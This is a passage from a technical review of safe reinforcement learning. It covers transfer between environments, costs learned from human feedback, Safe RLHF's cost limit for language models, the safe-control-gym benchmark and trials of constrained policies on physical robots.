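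All of these agents need an environment where their mistakes do little harm. In *Safely Transferring to Unsafe Environments with Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Knight and Achiam, 2020), a robot learns to avoid obstacles by sight in a low-stakes environment and then has to stay within its safety limits in a more complex, high-stakes one. This approach can fail if the two environments have different physics. Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025) address this case in *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents* and report that their policies stayed safe after the dynamics changed.

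The experiments support the part of the conjecture that says agents can learn about danger in one task and use that knowledge in another. They don't show that a cost limit works better for this than a penalty, since none of them compares the two when the same knowledge is transferred.

### Costs learned from feedback

The other problem from 2019 is learning the cost from people's judgements instead of writing it by hand. Safety Gym's simulator marks every unsafe step, but a person watching a robot is more likely to judge whether a whole episode was acceptable. The algorithm then has to work out which of the episode's 1,000 steps were unsafe.

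*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024) uses a person's judgments of whole episodes, and gives every state in an episode the same label as the episode. Many of these state labels are wrong, but the errors can be averaged out over many episodes. Suppose a person accepts 100 episodes and rejects 100. If the robot crosses open floor in all 200 but enters hazards only in the rejected ones, then half of the labels for open floor are "unsafe", compared with all of the labels for hazards. A network trained to predict the labels will learn this difference. Because a person can't judge every episode, the method also chooses which ones to show. On several Safety-Gymnasium tasks, agents trained this way did nearly as well as agents trained with the true cost.

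*TraCeS* (2025) also learns a cost for each step from verdicts on whole episodes. In its Bullet-Safety-Gym experiments, the safety of the policies varied widely with the method. When the robot ran between boundaries, average costs ranged from 13.8 to 55.2 for the ant and from 3.7 to 41.3 for the ball. TraCeS needed substantially fewer labelled episodes than a baseline that also started with no knowledge of the cost. On many tasks, its trade-off between reward and safety was competitive with that of a method that starts with partial knowledge.

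The labels in such experiments often come from a program. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025), for example, generates synthetic feedback from the DSRL datasets. Synthetic labels make experiments easy to run and repeat. Researchers can use them to test whether an algorithm can recover a cost from coarse labels, but not what happens when people give inconsistent answers or overlook a danger. A learned cost will also repeat any consistent mistake in its labels.

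### Safe RLHF: a cost limit for language models

The best-known use of human judgements as a cost is in training language models, which developers commonly do with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a second network, called the reward model, learns to predict which answer they prefer. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A single score can be a problem because a person may find a clear answer to a dangerous question both helpful and harmful.

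Josef Dai and colleagues separate the two judgements in *Safe RLHF* (2023). One network, the reward model $R$, learns from judgements about helpfulness. Another, the cost model $C$, learns from judgements about harm. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, the training problem is

$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\big[R(y,x)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}\big[C(y,x)\big]\le d$$

where $\theta$ stands for the language model's parameters. This is the same problem as in Safety Gym, with one answer as the episode and each token (a word or part of a word) as an action. The algorithm is also the same. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), which uses the method with a larger set of human judgements, names it as PPO-Lagrangian. The training objective even includes the division by $1+\lambda$ that Stooke and colleagues used in Safety Gym.

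In Safety Gym, the robot incurs a cost on the step where it does something unsafe. Dai and colleagues instead use reward and cost models that score only complete answers, so these models give zero reward and cost to every token before the last. The researchers also add a penalty for moving too far from the original language model, and split it evenly between reward and cost.

The multiplier follows a different rule as well. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that also take images, writes it as

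$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\,\lambda_k\,J_C$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $J_C$ is the cost relative to the limit, estimated with a moving average. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.1 and $J_C$ is 2. A multiplier of 1 rises to 1.22, but a multiplier of 0.1 rises only to 0.102. Safety Gym's rule would add 0.2 in both cases. The new rule keeps the multiplier above zero, but if it has become very small, it responds slowly when harmful answers become more common again.

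Five of the eight people who wrote *Safe RLHF*, including Dai, also worked on Safety-Gymnasium. These shared researchers and a shared algorithm, PPO-Lagrangian, are the clearest link between the robot benchmarks and language models. *Safe RLHF* uses none of the suites' tasks. *BeaverTails* (2023), an earlier dataset paper, says it follows the setting of safe reinforcement learning, but for PPO-Lagrangian it cites *Safe RLHF* rather than the Safety Gym paper, which used the algorithm as a baseline four years earlier.

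BeaverTails applied the method to Alpaca-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters. After training, the model's answers to prompts designed to elicit harmful responses had clearly lower costs. A cost model assigned these costs, so the measurement misses any kind of harm that the cost model doesn't detect.

The limit on average cost also has the same weakness as in Safety Gym, because a model that gives a very harmful answer to one prompt in 100 can still have a low average. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes several successors that change this limit. HC-RLHF replaces the average with a guarantee that holds with high confidence, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs. The paper's own method leaves the language model unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model writes its answer. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025)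 instead proposes a fixed penalty, which Ray and colleagues had argued against in 2019. Researchers on language models have kept reward and cost separate, but they disagree on the form of the limit and on whether to learn the multiplier.

### Benchmarks that start from known physics

An agent in Safety Gym starts training with no knowledge of how its body moves. Engineers who design controllers for real machines usually know something about how those machines move, and their methods require this knowledge. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021), a survey of both control and reinforcement learning, criticizes the existing reinforcement learning environments with constraints for lacking a common interface that supplied it.

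The same group built *safe-control-gym* (2021) to fill the gap. It simulates a pole balanced on a cart and a small drone that moves either up and down or in a vertical plane. The tasks are to hold a position and follow a path. The simulator provides the equations of motion and the constraints in symbolic form, so a program can calculate an action's effect before taking it.

Suppose a drone is climbing at 2 m/s towards a ceiling that it must not touch. If it cuts its motors, gravity slows it by 9.8 m/s every second, so it rises another 0.2 m before it stops. A controller that calculates this distance can let the drone climb until it is just over 0.2 m from the ceiling without ever having to hit it, whereas a PPO-Lagrangian agent learns the distance by hitting the ceiling many times.

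The calculation is only as accurate as its equations. If a steady gust reduces the drone's deceleration by 3 m/s², the drone needs about 0.3 m to stop and hits the ceiling. The benchmark therefore lets researchers repeatedly apply the same disturbance to the controls, the sensor readings or the machine's mass and balance, and test whether a method still satisfies the constraints. A thesis on the benchmark, *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning for Safe Robotics*, scores algorithms on whether they satisfy the constraints, whether they remain safe under disturbances, and how well they transfer. Safety Gym's standard protocol covers only whether they satisfy the constraints.

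The safe-control-gym benchmark is an alternative to the suites that also includes constraints, but it differs from Safety Gym in what an agent is assumed to know at the start. When a designer has good equations for a system, an agent that ignores them takes many unnecessary unsafe steps. Safety Gym can't show this because it gives none of the algorithms these equations. Safety Gym's assumption is more realistic for a robot among people, or for any system too complex to describe with equations. safe-control-gym also has only a few simple machines, so success there is weak evidence that an agent can navigate a crowded space.

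### Trials on physical robots

Gu and colleagues wrote in 2022 that most applications of reinforcement learning were simulations that ignored safety, and that real-world use was still far off. A few trials have since brought methods from this research closer to use on real machines.

Kovač and Farkaš (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in a Simulated Robotic Arm*, built a simulation of the Panda, a commercial robot arm, for use with Safety Gym's algorithms. In pilot experiments, PPO with a constraint learned the task as well as ordinary PPO and obeyed the safety rules better, but took longer to train. The results suggest that the algorithms can work on robot arms as well as on robots that drive around a floor, at least in simulation.

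*Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) tested a version of the Push task on a physical robot. The robot used the fingertip of its gripper to push a box across a flat surface to a goal while avoiding a circular hazard and a pillar. The policy had trained only in simulation and ran on the robot without further training.

The trial shows that a policy trained on input like Safety Gym's can control a real machine, but the researchers made the transfer from simulation easier. They changed the simulator to match the real objects' sizes and the gripper's shape, so the policy wasn't trained on the standard benchmark. They also converted the objects' locations into readings like those of Safety Gym's pseudo-lidar, so the policy didn't have to recognise anything. The method combines reinforcement learning with a separate planner for the robot's path, so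 its success isn't evidence that PPO-Lagrangian or CPO would work on their own.

Matching a simulator to reality by hand works for a box on a table, but is difficult when friction, weight or motor strength is uncertain. A common remedy is domain randomisation, which trains the policy on many versions of the simulator with different physics. Averaging the cost over these versions can hide danger. If a policy has a cost of 10 on a normal floor and 30 on a slippery one, its average of 20 is within a limit of 25, but the real floor may be the slippery one. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) includes the uncertainty about the real physics in the safety constraint, so the policy has to leave a margin. The paper proves a guarantee for the method and reports that it stayed safe on two physical robots while performing well.

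Both hardware projects trained their policies in simulation and then transferred them to the robot, whereas Ray and colleagues had expected training to move into the real world. When training stays in a simulator, safety during training matters less than whether the finished policy remains safe under real-world physics.
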